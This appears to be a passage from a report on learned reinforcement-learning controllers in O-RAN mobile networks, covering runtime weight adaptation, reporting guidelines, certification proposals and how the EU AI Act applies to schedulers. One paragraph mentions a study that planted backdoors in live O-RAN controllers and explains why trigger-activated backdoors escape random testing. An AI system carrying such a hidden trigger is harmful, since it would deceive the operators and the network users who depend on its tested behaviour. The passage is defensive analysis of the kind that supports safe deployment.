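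*Federated Neuroevolution O-RAN* (Kouchaki, Abdalla and Marojevic, 2025) addresses failures during operation. The learned controller, an xApp, monitors its own reward and sends its weights to a second program when performance drops. That program creates many variations of the weights, combines and mutates the best ones, and returns an improved set, while the controller keeps running. One cycle of this search takes between 120 milliseconds and 1 second, compared with 10 to 40 milliseconds for the controller's actions.

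Kouchaki and colleagues report improved robustness on a testbed with real O-RAN software but no radio hardware. The design has two weaknesses for use in infrastructure. The reward may fall only because the network has become busier, in which case new weights may not help. The controller also starts using new weights immediately, so the weights in use are no longer the ones that passed an acceptance test. Kouchaki and colleagues suggest that future versions could screen new weights first and return to a saved version if the reward diverges. Until then, the method can adapt a controller but is not a safe fallback.

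Lu and colleagues report that, in network slicing, reusing and combining earlier controllers reduced the variance of the reward by 64.6% under unseen network conditions. The lower variance makes adaptation more predictable but does not guarantee a minimum level of service.

They also describe attacks on O-RAN software, including one study that planted backdoors on a live deployment. A controller with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain input pattern activates it. Random layouts would almost never contain that pattern, so even thousands of tests without failures provide little protection. The operator also has to check where the weights and training data came from. Checking that the software hasn't changed since delivery would detect later tampering, but not a backdoor introduced during training.

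### Reporting guidelines and O-RAN testing

Lu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for O-RAN has no widely used set of benchmarks, so a good result may come from a favourable test set-up. Their guidelines ask researchers to report:

- several training runs with confidence intervals, instead of only the best run
- the complete observations, actions and reward, along with the training settings and the control interval
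- at least three kinds of baseline: a simple rule, a non-learned optimisation method where feasible, and standard reinforcement-learning methods
- how sensitive the results are to the weights in the reward, unless the benchmark fixes them
- where the controller runs, which measurements it receives and how often, and the measured delay in computing and delivering its actions
- results under traffic bursts, changed mobility, unseen demand, noisy measurements and late data, and preferably under attack

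These guidelines would prevent many of the ambiguities in the studies described earlier. They rule out, for example, a table of average scores without a measure of spread. But they are meant to make research reproducible, and an operator has to judge one particular controller. The report on that controller should also identify the exact weights and scaling table, give the number of failures in each condition, and state whether training included that condition, as 3GPP's generalisation cases do.

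The O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry consortium behind the O-RAN architecture, organises test events called PlugFests and works with Open Testing and Integration Centres on certificates and badges. For conventional components, certification can cover correct use of the interfaces, operation with other manufacturers' equipment, performance and security. Lu and colleagues point out that a learned controller could use every interface correctly and still make unstable decisions in unfamiliar conditions. They know of no unified certification profile for controllers based on reinforcement learning.

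They therefore propose adding a level called intelligence assurance. Their sample profile asks for evidence such as:

| What to verify | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Timing | Delays in computing and delivering actions under load, including the longest ones |
| Safe actions | Action limits, the rate of violations and a log of fallback activations |
| Robustness | Results with traffic bursts, changed mobility, noisy or missing data, and attacks |
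| Coexistence | Tests with several control programs running together |
| Recovery | Tests of updating, rolling back and removing the controller |

The profile sets no pass marks, so it can complement the floors in an acceptance test but not replace them. It is also a proposal by researchers, so an O-RAN certificate today is not evidence that a learned scheduler protects its worst-served users.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

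The EU's AI Act sets extensive requirements for high-risk AI systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which can include public mobile networks. Whether a learned scheduler is high-risk therefore depends mainly on whether it counts as a safety component.

The EU changed the definition in 2026. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. The amended Article 6 excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. These changes have been in force since 27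 July 2026.

The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the provider determines a system's intended purpose. A scheduler whose provider offers it only to increase throughput therefore has no safety function, and it is probably not a safety component if its failure would merely slow downloads. A scheduler designed to protect emergency calls probably is one.

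A throughput scheduler is hard to classify if its failure could leave an emergency caller without service. Its stated purpose suggests that it is excluded, but the possible consequences of failure could mean that it is included. An operator might argue that a failure would not endanger anyone, because emergency calls have priority and a tested fallback takes over in time. The acceptance and fallback tests would be important evidence, and the argument would be much weaker if they showed that some callers at the edge of coverage lose service. The amended text does not mention schedulers, so an operator in this position needs legal advice.

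A separate part of the Act covers AI in regulated products. Under the 2026 changes, a product does not meet this part's condition for being high-risk if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks, such as radio interference, that don't affect health or safety. A base station's radio approval therefore does not by itself make its scheduler high-risk.

The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Systems that follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in development.

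If a scheduler counts as high-risk, its training, validation and test data will have to meet quality criteria, and its technical documentation will have to demonstrate compliance. If an operator becomes the new provider of a high-risk system because of changes it made, the original supplier generally has to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. That duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system, so operators should check the contract before giving a throughput scheduler a safety role.
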